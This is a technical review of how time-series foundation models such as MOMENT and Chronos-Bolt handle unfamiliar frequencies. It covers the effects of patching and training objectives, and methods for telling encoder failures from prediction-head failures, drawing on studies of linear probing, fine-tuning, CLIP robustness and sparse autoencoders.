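Varying the Freq-Synth recipe shows the cost on real data. The table gives errors averaged over all six models for forecasts of 96 steps.

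| Frequencies in the synthetic training data | Seven-dataset average | Electricity | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cycle and its harmonics | 0.407 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| Several common natural cycles | 0.493 | 0.387 | 0.240 |
| Random frequencies | 0.641 | 0.856 | 0.216 |

From the narrowest mix to the widest, the error triples on the electricity data but falls on the weather data. Broader training data can help or hurt, depending on how strongly one cycle dominates the target. The last row may also overstate the confusion, because a random mix may contain few examples near the right frequency, and some of the extra error could come from the model having seen too few such examples.

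An experimenter who adds a missing band to the pretraining data also has to measure the error in the old bands. If the new band displaces examples of the old ones, or the network has no spare capacity, the average error can rise even though the data now covers the missing band. Keeping the number of old examples fixed and repeating the test with a larger network would show which of these was responsible.

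Fine-tuning does not entirely remove the effect of pretraining on poorly chosen frequencies. The researchers fine-tuned TTM, Timer and PatchTST on 10% of each target dataset. The versions pretrained on matching synthetic waves still had average errors 11% to 20% lower than those pretrained on real data.

### What patches do to a wave

An encoder that works on patches has two sources of information about the frequency of a wave: its shape within each patch and how far it advances from one patch to the next. If a wave has $k$ cycles in a 512-step window and each patch has $L$ steps, the advance per patch is

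$$\frac{kL}{512}\ \text{cycles}.$$

With MOMENT's 8-step patches, a 5-cycle wave advances by 0.08 of a cycle from one patch to the next. A 69-cycle wave advances by 1.08 cycles, which leaves it at the same point in its cycle as the 5-cycle wave, so the encoder can only tell the two apart by the shape within the patch. That shape indicates frequency only roughly. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that cutting out a patch spreads each wave's power across the spectrum (spectral leakage) and merges waves whose frequencies are too close. By the paper's criterion, two waves in a mixture merge within a single patch of length $L$ if they are less than about $512/L$ cycles per window apart, which is 64 for MOMENT.

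MOMENT therefore has to combine many patches to separate waves of 45 and 46 cycles. Wang and colleagues asked for the sum of several frequencies within one band, which needs this kind of separation. Patching may explain some of MOMENT's high errors even in the seen bands. If so, the reference error would also be high.

When $kL/512$ is a whole number, every patch is identical, so the wave appears not to advance from one patch to the next. With 8-step patches this happens at 64 cycles per window and its multiples, and with 16-step patches at 32 and its multiples. The frequency can still be recovered. Tian and colleagues point out that a patch containing a whole number of cycles keeps everything needed to reconstruct a periodic signal. Identical patches also narrow the frequency to a multiple of $512/L$, and the shape of the wave within a patch shows which multiple. A network that fails on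 such a wave has therefore failed to use information present in its input.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* raises the opposite concern, that patches distort a repeating pattern when they do not line up with it. A model can forecast a periodic series by finding an earlier stretch that matches the latest one and copying what followed. This is easiest if the repeats fall at the same place within their patches. Alignment may therefore help with forecasting while making the frequency harder to identify. Real series rarely align exactly with a patch, so misalignment is probably the more common problem.

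Tian and colleagues propose TimeFT, which replaces patches with pieces of the spectrum. It applies the Fourier transform to the whole series, cuts the spectrum into bands, shifts each band down to low frequencies and converts it back into a slowly varying signal that needs few samples. TimeFT reduced PatchTST's average forecasting error from 0.503 to 0.417 on ETTh1 and from 0.372 to 0.348 on ETTm1. PatchTST trains on the same dataset that it forecasts, so unfamiliar frequencies can't account for much of the original error. Tian and colleagues did not test TimeFT in foundation models because pretraining them again would have been too expensive.

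### Chronos-Bolt and multiples of 32

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* looks for the effect of identical patches in the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, which has 16-step patches. The researchers treated a 512-step window as one second, so a frequency in hertz (Hz) is the number of cycles per window. They gave the frozen model sine waves of 2 to 250 Hz and trained probes on its decoder, the part that turns the encoded input into a forecast. In each of seven tasks, a probe classified waves as above or below a boundary frequency.

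The researchers scored the probes by description length. A probe receives the examples in batches. Before it learns from a batch, it has to predict the labels, and it pays a cost that depends on the probability it gave to each correct answer. The total cost in bits is

$$L=-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the model's representation of signal $i$, $y_i$ is the label, and $p$ is the probability from the probe as it stood before that batch. Guessing between two labels costs one bit each time, while giving 99% to the correct answer costs only 0.014 bits. The score is the proportion of bits saved compared with guessing. It rewards a probe that learns quickly, so a high score means that the frequency is easy to extract.

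In all four blocks of the decoder, the saving was close to 100%. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, there was no saving, so the probes were not just memorising their examples. This is evidence against a weak general representation in Chronos-Bolt, at least for coarse distinctions between bands. Pandey and colleagues found Chronos and MOMENT weak at a harder task, reading the exact frequency. The random-label control also does not show that pretraining was responsible, because an untrained copy of Chronos-Bolt might do almost as well on clean sine waves.

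At the output layer, average accuracy fell to 96%, with isolated failures at 32, 112, 160 and 224 Hz. The researchers attribute these mainly to identical patches, which occur at multiples of 32 Hz. However, the probes also failed at 112 Hz, which isn't a multiple of 32, and did not fail at 96 Hz, which is a multiple. The researchers acknowledge both exceptions and suggest that other parts of the network change the effect.

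Their sampling method suggests another explanation. To avoid duplicates, they used only as many windows of each wave as it has distinct starting points, which is

$$\frac{512}{\gcd(f,512)}-1$$

for a wave of $f$ Hz, up to a fixed cap. The formula gives 15 windows at 32, 96, 160 and 224 Hz and 31 at 112 Hz, but 511 at any odd frequency. After the split into training, validation and test sets, only a few windows would be left to measure accuracy at 32 Hz, and the probe would have seen few examples of that wave in training. Scarcity would explain why 112 Hz is among the failures, which identical patches can't. With so few test windows, chance could also explain why 96 Hz is not.

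The researchers could check this with signals from a later part of the study, where they generated 100 random starting points for every frequency. If probes trained on these signals still failed at 32 Hz, scarcity would not be the reason. They could test the patching explanation directly with a version of the model that uses a different patch length. If patching is the cause, the failures should move to new frequencies.

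MOMENT may be a second case. Goswami and colleagues tested how well it fills gaps in sine waves and report a spike in the error at a frequency setting of 64. If that setting counts cycles per 512-step window, each of MOMENT's 8-step patches holds exactly one cycle, as Chronos-Bolt's patches do at 32 Hz. This alignment might cause the spike, but identical patches should make the gaps easy to fill, because the network only has to copy a visible patch into each one. Perhaps the network uses differences between patches to identify the wave and cannot do so when the patches are identical. Testing settings of 63 and 65, and a model with a different patch length, would show whether alignment causes the spike. If it does, the spike is not evidence for memorised bands or for a weak representation in every band.

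### Erasing frequency from Chronos-Bolt

A probe can find information that the model does not use. The Chronos-Bolt study therefore also removed information about frequency from the decoder and checked whether the forecasts got worse. It used LEACE, which changes the representations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can tell low frequencies from high ones. The model then forecast 512 steps, 64 at a time, with each forecast added to the input for the next. The researchers compared the dominant frequency of the full forecast with that of the original wave.

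| Where the researchers erased the information | Typical frequency error (RMSE, in Hz) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 137.71 |
| Output layer only | 134.25 |
| Last decoder block only | 139.92 |
| All blocks and the output layer | 140.11 |
| All of these except the first block | 140.75 |

Most of the changes are statistically significant but tiny. The largest increase is 2%, and erasing the information from the output layer alone reduced the error. The researchers conclude that erasure is enough to impair the forecasts. They also conclude that Chronos-Bolt stores frequency redundantly or in nonlinear form, because the error stayed below the 145 Hz they would expect if all information about frequency were lost.

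The unaltered model is a poor baseline for this test. Its forecasts are accurate only up to about 25 Hz, and they collapse above 130 Hz. Its error of 137.71 Hz is already 95% of the error for a complete loss of information. Always answering 126 Hz, the middle of the range, would give an error of about 72 Hz. Because the model has so little accuracy to lose, a small effect does not show that the information is redundant. Repeating the test on waves below 25 Hz would be more informative.

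Probes of the decoder blocks separate low from high frequencies almost perfectly across the whole range, yet the model can't continue most of the waves. Its representation therefore contains some frequency information even in unseen bands. The fault must lie either in finer details that the probes did not test, such as the exact frequency, or in the step from representation to forecast.

### Why models favour slow components

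Chronos-Bolt's failure above 25 Hz could still result from its pretraining data, which may contain mostly slow cycles. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* finds a cause in the architecture. The researchers tested two Chronos-Bolt models on signals that combine a slow wave and a fast one. The model that reads 16-step patches largely missed the fast wave, while the one that reads single measurements captured it much better. If both models trained on the same data, the data can't explain this difference.

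The paper proves that the layer turning each patch into a vector places patches from a narrow frequency band close together in a small part of the vector space. Vectors from different bands point in nearly unrelated directions, even if the layer's weights are random, so later layers can attend to low-frequency patches and ignore high-frequency ones. With very short patches, all the vectors share the same small part of the space, and the network can't separate them so easily.

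This explains why a network with long patches can favour one band, but not why it favours the slow one. The researchers suggest that slow components carry the main structure of most time series, while fast ones are often noise, so training directs the network's attention towards slow patches. They found that slow patches dominated attention in Chronos-Bolt, though they have not worked out the training process in detail. On this account, the bias comes from both the architecture and the data. A corpus whose main structure was fast might reverse the bias, and in the crossed design that reversal would look like a memorised band.

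The bias is sometimes useful. With enough outliers added to a sine wave, the model with 16-step patches did better than the one that reads single measurements, because it smoothed the outliers away. Shortening the patches to capture fast waves may therefore make a model more sensitive to noise.

A pattern's size, as well as its frequency, affects how well a model forecasts it. The original Chronos sorts each measurement into one of a fixed number of bins and learns a separate representation for each bin, which exaggerates small differences between values. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai give similar values similar representations. As the gap in size between a large pattern and a small one grew, these three models became worse at forecasting the small pattern, while Chronos still captured it. In real data, high-frequency components are often small, so a model that misses small patterns can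 seem to have a problem with high frequencies.

### What the training objective rewards

Even with suitable data and patches, a model learns only what reduces its training error. According to the study of EEG models discussed earlier, this is a problem for reconstruction because a strong slow background contributes far more to the error than a weak rhythm. MOMENT is also trained by reconstruction, and Goswami and colleagues found that it reconstructs slow waves better than fast ones. The cause could be its pretraining data, patches or objective.

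Their tests on real data suggest one way the objective could contribute. They hid stretches of 8 steps and compared MOMENT, without further training, with a straight line across each gap. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Time between readings | Straight line | MOMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 minutes | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | 0.165 | 0.202 |
| ETTm2 | 15 minutes | 0.062 | 0.078 |
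| ETTh1 | 1 hour | 0.775 | 0.402 |
| ETTh2 | 1 hour | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Electricity | 1 hour | 0.737 | 0.250 |

Straight-line interpolation wins on all three datasets with frequent readings and loses on all three hourly ones. An 8-step gap covers a third of a day in hourly data but only a twelfth in 15-minute data, where the signal has little time to change direction. A network can therefore fill most gaps in slow signals by joining the ends, without estimating the frequency. If it learns to do this, it will reconstruct slow signals well but represent their frequency poorly. Its pretraining loss would be low despite a weak general representation, and adding more slow signals would not correct this. Hiding longer stretches might, because a straight line fits poorly once the gap covers much of a cycle.

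Forecasting objectives can suppress fast waves in another way. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible futures. Suppose it knows the frequency of a wave exactly but is unsure of its timing, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $\tau$ steps. For a wave of height $A$ and period $P$, the best forecast is then a wave of height

$$A\,e^{-2\pi^2\tau^2/P^2}.$$

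With a timing error of 2 steps, a 5-cycle wave keeps 99% of its height, while a 50-cycle wave keeps only 47%. The forecast of the fast wave looks as though the model had barely detected it, even though its frequency is correct. The encoder may be fine in such a case, so the failure is not evidence of either memorised bands or a weak representation.

The study of design choices shows the same averaging in simpler series, which jump between 0 and 1. Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM made similar forecasts when the jumps followed a regular pattern, but not when the jumps were random. On the random series, TimesFM, which trains on squared error, predicted values near the average. Chronos-Bolt, which trains on an error that favours the median, also predicted values between 0 and 1. Chronos, which learns a probability for each bin, still predicted 0 or 1.

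Median forecasts flatten a wave less than averages do when the timing is only slightly uncertain, but a wave with completely unknown timing still becomes a flat line. The forecasts in the erasure test were medians, and the model received each one as input for the next, so any flattening could build up over the eight rounds. This may partly explain why Chronos-Bolt could not continue waves that its decoder had represented well enough for the probes. Training the same network on the same data with Chronos's objective would test this. Comparing the two published models can't settle the question, because they also differ in their patches and how they represent each value.

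## Encoder or prediction head: finding where a failure lies

A model can produce a bad output even when its encoder has captured the relevant information, as the Chronos-Bolt probes showed. The prediction head learned to use the encoder's features on old data, and it may be the part that fails on new data.

A head can fail because it relies on the wrong features. Suppose an encoder records both how fast a bearing vibrates and how rough the vibration is. In the old factory, the worn bearings happen to be in the fastest machines, so the head learns to predict wear from speed. In a new factory where wear and speed are unrelated, the head makes many mistakes, although the representation still contains roughness, which would give the right answer.

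A head can also extrapolate badly from good features. Suppose an encoder represents a wave of $k$ cycles per window by the single number $z=\sqrt{k}$, which identifies every frequency exactly. A linear head trained on waves of 4 to 9 cycles will learn roughly $k\approx5z-6$, which is never off by more than a quarter of a cycle in that range. For a wave of 49 cycles, $z$ is 7 and the head predicts 29. A new linear head on the same encoder, trained on waves of 40 to 60 cycles, would be accurate to within half a cycle in that range.

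### Training a new head

To find out whether the encoder or the head is at fault, a researcher can freeze the encoder, train a new head on labelled examples of the new data and test it on further examples. Comparing its score with the old head's score on the same test examples shows how much changing the head matters. Comparing it with the score of a head trained on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much depends on pretraining. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on the new data, serves as the reference model.

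| Result on the new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new head far outperforms the old one and nearly matches the network trained from scratch | The encoder's features are good, but the old head doesn't suit the new data |
| The new head does little better than the old one, while the network trained from scratch does well | The encoder lacks the features the task needs, or stores them in a form this head can't use |
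| The new head does no better than a head on the untrained encoder | Pretraining contributed nothing useful for this task |
| Even the network trained from scratch does badly | The labels are noisy or too few, or the task is hard for this design |

A large gain from a new head doesn't always mean the old one extrapolated badly. Under a relation shift, the old head may have been right about the old data, and the new head does better because it learns the new labelling rule. This may have happened on Sentiment140, where the rule changed along with the tweets.

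A strong head can hide a poor encoder. In the extreme case, if the encoder returns the signal unchanged and the head is a large network, the combination will score well with enough labels even though the encoder contributes nothing. Even a linear head can be powerful if the encoder outputs many features, as MOMENT does. Training the same kind of head on an untrained encoder provides a control for this.

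A weak head can make a good encoder look bad. For example, if the label depends on the size of a feature but not its sign, a linear head can't use that feature, while a head with one hidden layer can. Both kinds of head are therefore worth trying, each with its own untrained control.

### What new heads recovered

In 2022, several groups used new heads to argue that researchers were blaming encoders for the faults of heads. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, split the drop in accuracy into two parts. Write $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ for accuracy on old and new data, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ for heads trained on each. Then

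$$A_{\text{old}}(h_{\text{old}})-A_{\text{new}}(h_{\text{old}})=\underbrace{A_{\text{new}}(h_{\text{new}})-A_{\text{new}}(h_{\text{old}})}_{\text{linear head bias}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{old}}(h_{\text{old}})-A_{\text{new}}(h_{\text{new}})}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}.$$

Shi and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on the old data: supervised encoders, self-supervised ones such as SimCLR, and autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. The table gives average accuracies, some calculated from the differences they report.

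| Dataset | Encoder | Old data, old head | New data, old head | New data, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Autoencoders | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| | Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| | Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Camelyon17 | Autoencoders | 86.7% | 55.2% | 86.9% |
| | Self-supervised | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| | Supervised | 90.3% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| FMoW | Autoencoders | 27.8% | 15.5% | 22.8% |
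| | Self-supervised | 38.7% | 22.3% | 29.6% |
| | Supervised | 73.3% | 28.7% | 35.6% |

Each MNIST-CIFAR image combines a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a plane, and the task is to classify the photograph. In the old data, zeros always appear with cars and ones with planes. In the new data, the pairing is random. Heads trained on the old data all do about as well as guessing on the new data, so their scores don't reveal any difference between the encoders. Heads trained on the new data show that the encoders trained without labels had kept much of the information in the photographs, while the supervised encoder had kept almost none that a linear head could use.

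The task in Camelyon17 is to detect breast cancer in tissue scans from a hospital that was absent from the training data. With the autoencoders, a new head recovers the whole drop of more than 30 points. However, Shi and colleagues trained the new heads on a tenth of the new hospital's images and tested them on the rest. If parts of the same tissue slide fell into both sets, the new heads may have learned what particular slides look like. Their main results also leave out an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the recovery a linear head could achieve by itself.

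Low shift sensitivity, which Shi and colleagues treat as desirable, can also result from a weak general representation, because an encoder with low accuracy to begin with can't lose much. The autoencoders show this on FMoW, a set of satellite images scored by accuracy in the worst region. Their shift sensitivity is only 5 points, against 38 for the supervised encoder, but they are less accurate than the supervised encoder on the new images too.

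Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a more favourable view of supervised encoders. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pictured against land or water backgrounds. A network trained with matching backgrounds in 95% of images correctly classified 73.8% of the images in its worst group, such as water birds on land. A network trained with matching backgrounds in every image classified only 38.4% correctly. Yet both networks reached about 94% when tested on plain grey backgrounds, almost as high as a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

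The networks had therefore kept the features that identify birds but gave too much weight to the background. Since they started from ImageNet weights, they may have had those features before they saw any biased data. To address this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on paired images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new linear head trained on balanced data could classify the other half of the image well. With a perfect correlation, this still worked if the other half showed clothing or another digit, but not if it showed a car or truck. This exception agrees with what Shi and colleagues found, since a supervised network gains nothing from learning a hard feature when an easy one already predicts every label.

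Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, came closest to the full set of comparisons. They fine-tuned an image network on several types of images, froze its encoder, and trained a linear head on labelled examples of all those types plus one that the encoder had not been trained on. The head's accuracy on the new type was 10 to 15 points above that of the best existing methods, which had no access to those examples. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all types, but about 5 points lower on a few.

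As a control, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the same kind of head on features from before fine-tuning. These features did not reliably give good results, so the success wasn't just due to the large number of features. This is also a reason for caution about foundation models, because a new head on an encoder that had only been pretrained was often not enough. The good features came from fine-tuning on related labelled images.

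### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also make an encoder worse on new data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained how this happens in a two-layer linear network. An invented case with two inputs shows the mechanism. The encoder computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies it by $v$. The correct output is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has already found the perfect feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$. In the training examples for the task, $x_2$ is always 0. The head starts at $v=0$, and training proceeds in very small steps:

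1. The prediction is 0 at first, so training increases $v$.
2. Once $v$ is above 0, increasing $b_1$ also reduces the error, so training changes the encoder and the head together.
3. Training never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is 0 in every example.
4. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, which happens at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$.

The model now predicts $x_1+0.79x_2$. This is exact on the old data, but the response to $x_2$ is 21% too small because the head has adjusted to a stretched version of the first input, while the second input kept its original scale. With linear probing, $b_1$ stays at 1 and $v$ rises to 1, so the prediction is right for every input.

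This suggests training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network, a method Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the example, the error would be zero before fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six image tasks and ten shifted test sets, using encoders such as CLIP.

| Method | Average accuracy, old data | Average accuracy, new data |
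|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the data used for fine-tuning, so the theory predicts that full fine-tuning does little damage there. The theory also requires good pretrained features. With an older, weaker encoder, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on new data.

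The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of old images by an average of 0.0188 and those of new images by 0.0167. The old images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the example the feature for the new direction doesn't change at all. Starting from a trained head reduced both movements to about 0.001, which supports the proposed remedy more than the explanation.

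A fine-tuned model's failure on new data may come from fine-tuning rather than from the pretrained encoder. To tell which, a researcher can freeze the original encoder and train only a prediction head on the fine-tuning data. If this version does better on the new data, fine-tuning hurt performance there.

### Extrapolation and biased task data

Later work found that protecting pretrained features helps with only some failures. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining can help with failures of extrapolation but not with failures caused by biases in the task data.

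Their argument starts with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose that all the task's training inputs lie in a subspace $W$, and that training begins from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ supplied by pretraining. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{ref}}+\operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the task data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input. If the inputs were the power in a slow band and a fast band, and no training signal had any fast power, training would leave the weight on fast power as pretraining had set it. But the weight on slow power would end up the same whatever its starting value, so pretraining couldn't correct a misleading pattern in the slow band.

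Deep networks don't obey this formula exactly, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on images by measuring effective robustness. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data quite well. Effective robustness is the amount by which a pretrained model's accuracy on new data exceeds that prediction. On ImageNet-V2, a close copy of ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points, although the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some models exceeded the prediction by a wide margin.

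They then created four shifts by altering ImageNet. The first two introduced nothing unfamiliar. In one, a colour tint that was correlated with the label in training no longer was, and in the other, the class proportions changed. In the third shift, the images had tints absent from training, and in the fourth, they were upside down. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the first two shifts but a substantial amount to the last two. This was true even with LP-FT, the method Kumar and colleagues proposed, so LP-FT doesn't remove biases in the task data.

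To test natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones, then used it to divide each shifted set into familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking images. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-V2 it helped with neither group, which they attribute to the images being harder rather than to a need to extrapolate. They may be right, but then an unfamiliar appearance doesn't guarantee that pretraining will help.

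Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining raised accuracy under every shift they tested, including spurious correlations. The two findings are compatible. A pretrained model may be more accurate on both old and new data and still have no effective robustness, because its gain on new data is no larger than expected from its gain on old data.

If the two kinds of failure have different causes, fixing both should help more than fixing only one. On satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with Kirichenko and colleagues' method, training a new last layer on equal numbers of images from each region. Pretraining and the new last layer corrected largely different mistakes, and using both corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

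They also trained models to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave little effective robustness, since the model could still use gender as a clue. They then made a set of only 64 images, all of women, by pairing each original portrait with a copy with the hair colour changed. The model fine-tuned on these images was more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset, and it also worked on men, although the small dataset contained none. Models trained from scratch needed many more of the edited images to reach a similar accuracy, so the pretrained encoder was responsible for much of the extrapolation.

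### Features that pretraining left out

A new head or better task data can't help if the encoder has discarded what the task needs. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that this can happen even when the pretraining data include the task. Their example is supervised pretraining on a mixture of tasks, with two possible features. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have positive labels, and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have negative ones. Each of four tasks leaves out one point, so a linear classifier can solve it with a single feature. For instance, the first feature is enough if $(-1,0)$ is missing, and the second is enough if $(0,-1)$ is missing.

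In the mixture, all four points occur and no straight line separates the labels. The best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point and needs only one feature to classify the other three. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to drop features that don't reduce the error further. If the network keeps only the first feature, a linear head can reach at most 75% accuracy on the task that lacks $(0,-1)$, even though that task was in the pretraining data.

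In this example, a nonlinear head would hide the loss completely, because the first feature is 0 for every negative point and 1 or −1 for every positive one. Yang and colleagues extend their argument to full fine-tuning by assuming that the weights barely move, so the fine-tuned model is approximately a linear combination of fixed features. The argument is weaker when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot. It also concerns pretraining with labels, whereas a model such as MOMENT has to keep whatever helps it reconstruct signals.

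For evidence from real networks, Yang and colleagues return to the paired images used by Kirichenko and colleagues. With a 99% correlation in the original training data, new heads reached 94% when the second half showed clothing and 81% when it showed vehicles, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly. Yang and colleagues attribute the gaps to missing features. But Kirichenko and colleagues describe their reference networks as trained and tested on images with the misleading half blacked out. If the higher figures come from those networks, part of each gap may be due to their easier task.

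Combining several encoders gives more direct evidence. Four copies of a network can be trained separately on ImageNet, from different random starts, and their features fed to one head. Yang and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on other image collections by up to 9%, compared with a single network of the same total size. All the networks were trained on the same images, so a lack of data can't explain the difference. The single network probably failed to learn features that some of the smaller ones learned.

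Their comparison of genomic models is harder to interpret. Supervised networks built with a workflow called DASHA averaged 0.761 on a set of DNA tasks, against 0.725 for the best of ten pretrained models. But a standard supervised network, Wide ResNet, scored 0.694, below four of the pretrained models. The advantage therefore depends on which supervised network is used, and doesn't by itself show that the pretrained encoders lack features.

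### Radio signals and measuring conditions

An encoder can also preserve the wrong information more prominently than the right information. In *Observations Drift, Structures Remain*, Gui, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two encoders pretrained to reconstruct radio signals, EMind and SpectrumFM, represent a signal's modulation (the way a radio wave carries data) or its recording conditions. They compared the representations of pairs of signals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They also trained linear heads on the frozen encoders to identify either the source dataset or the modulation, with three options each time.

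| | EMind | SpectrumFM |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: same modulation, different datasets | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Similarity: different modulations, same dataset | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy in identifying the dataset | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy in identifying the modulation | 62.1% | 57.9% |

Both encoders produced representations that were more similar for signals from the same dataset than for signals with the same modulation, though the difference was tiny for SpectrumFM. Sampling rate had a similar effect. EMind's representations had a similarity of 0.20 for signals with the same modulation at different rates, and 0.37 for signals with different modulations at the same rate.

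The heads for modulation were trained on labelled examples from all three datasets, so their low accuracy can't come from using an old head on new data. The signals probably contain more information about modulation than these heads recovered. After full fine-tuning, EMind reached 64% on one dataset with 24 kinds of modulation, while the frozen encoder reached 62% with only three kinds, though noise levels may have differed between the two tests. This suggests that the frozen encoder represents modulation poorly, at least in a form that a linear head can use.

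The high accuracy in identifying datasets is weaker evidence, because datasets can differ in obvious ways, such as their noise. Even an untrained encoder might separate them, as the untrained GPT-2 did with tweets. Gui and colleagues attribute the result to pretraining by reconstruction on mixed recordings and propose a different objective. But the version of SpectrumFM they tested had been trained on only one of the three datasets, so mixing datasets can't have caused its result.

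Gui and colleagues also trained models on signals at several sampling rates and tested them at unseen rates, which is another spectral shift. On one dataset, a model with ordinary relative positions had an accuracy of 63% at seen rates and 33% at unseen ones. Giving the model each patch's position in physical time instead of its number in the sequence raised accuracy at unseen rates to 40% on this dataset and by 6 to 11 points on three others. Part of the failure therefore came from how the network represented time, but drops of more than 20 points remained. Training a new head on signals at the unseen rates would show how much of the remaining drop the encoder causes.

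### When the fault lies between encoder and head

Some systems convert an encoder's representation into another set of features before a head uses it, and this step can fail by itself. A sparse autoencoder, for example, converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features help a linear head cope with an input shift. They trained one head directly on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and another on selected sparse features, then tested both on eight datasets with changes such as translated text or altered names.

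The heads on sparse features often did worse on the shifted text than those on the original activations. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single sparse feature separated English texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase alone in 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so it worked much like a memorised band, but for a language rather than a frequency range.

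Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the heads were relying on irrelevant features. In two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so poor feature selection was not the main problem. The language model was not the main problem either, since heads that used its original activations generally coped better. Someone who tested only the sparse features could easily have blamed the language model for information that the sparse autoencoder had lost.

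## How far pretraining exposure explains results on images and text

When a model does well on data that is supposed to be new, its encoder may have general features, or its pretraining may have included that kind of data. Researchers have studied this question closely with CLIP because they can remove images from a public collection, train CLIP on the rest and test which abilities remain. Language models raise a related question about outputs, since a model may give the right answer mainly because that answer is common.

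### Why CLIP copes with new kinds of images

CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web. Training moves each image's representation closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP compares the image's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, using the phrases in place of a trained classification head.

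Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on 400 million images, lose only about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of this difference: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the loss function used in training. It compares models by effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts.

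To test the effect of captions, one study recovered the original text that people had posted with 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and their text was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels.

They then tried to match CLIP's robustness without a language model. They pretrained an encoder with SimCLR on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. For labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them 1.7 million labelled images for fine-tuning. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the full collection.

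The test phrases and the loss didn't explain the robustness either. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. That left the training distribution, and Fang and colleagues concluded that its diversity was the main cause.

A diverse collection could help because its varied photographs teach an encoder more general features, or because it contains many drawings. In the second case, a test on drawings isn't a test on an unseen regime. Fang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

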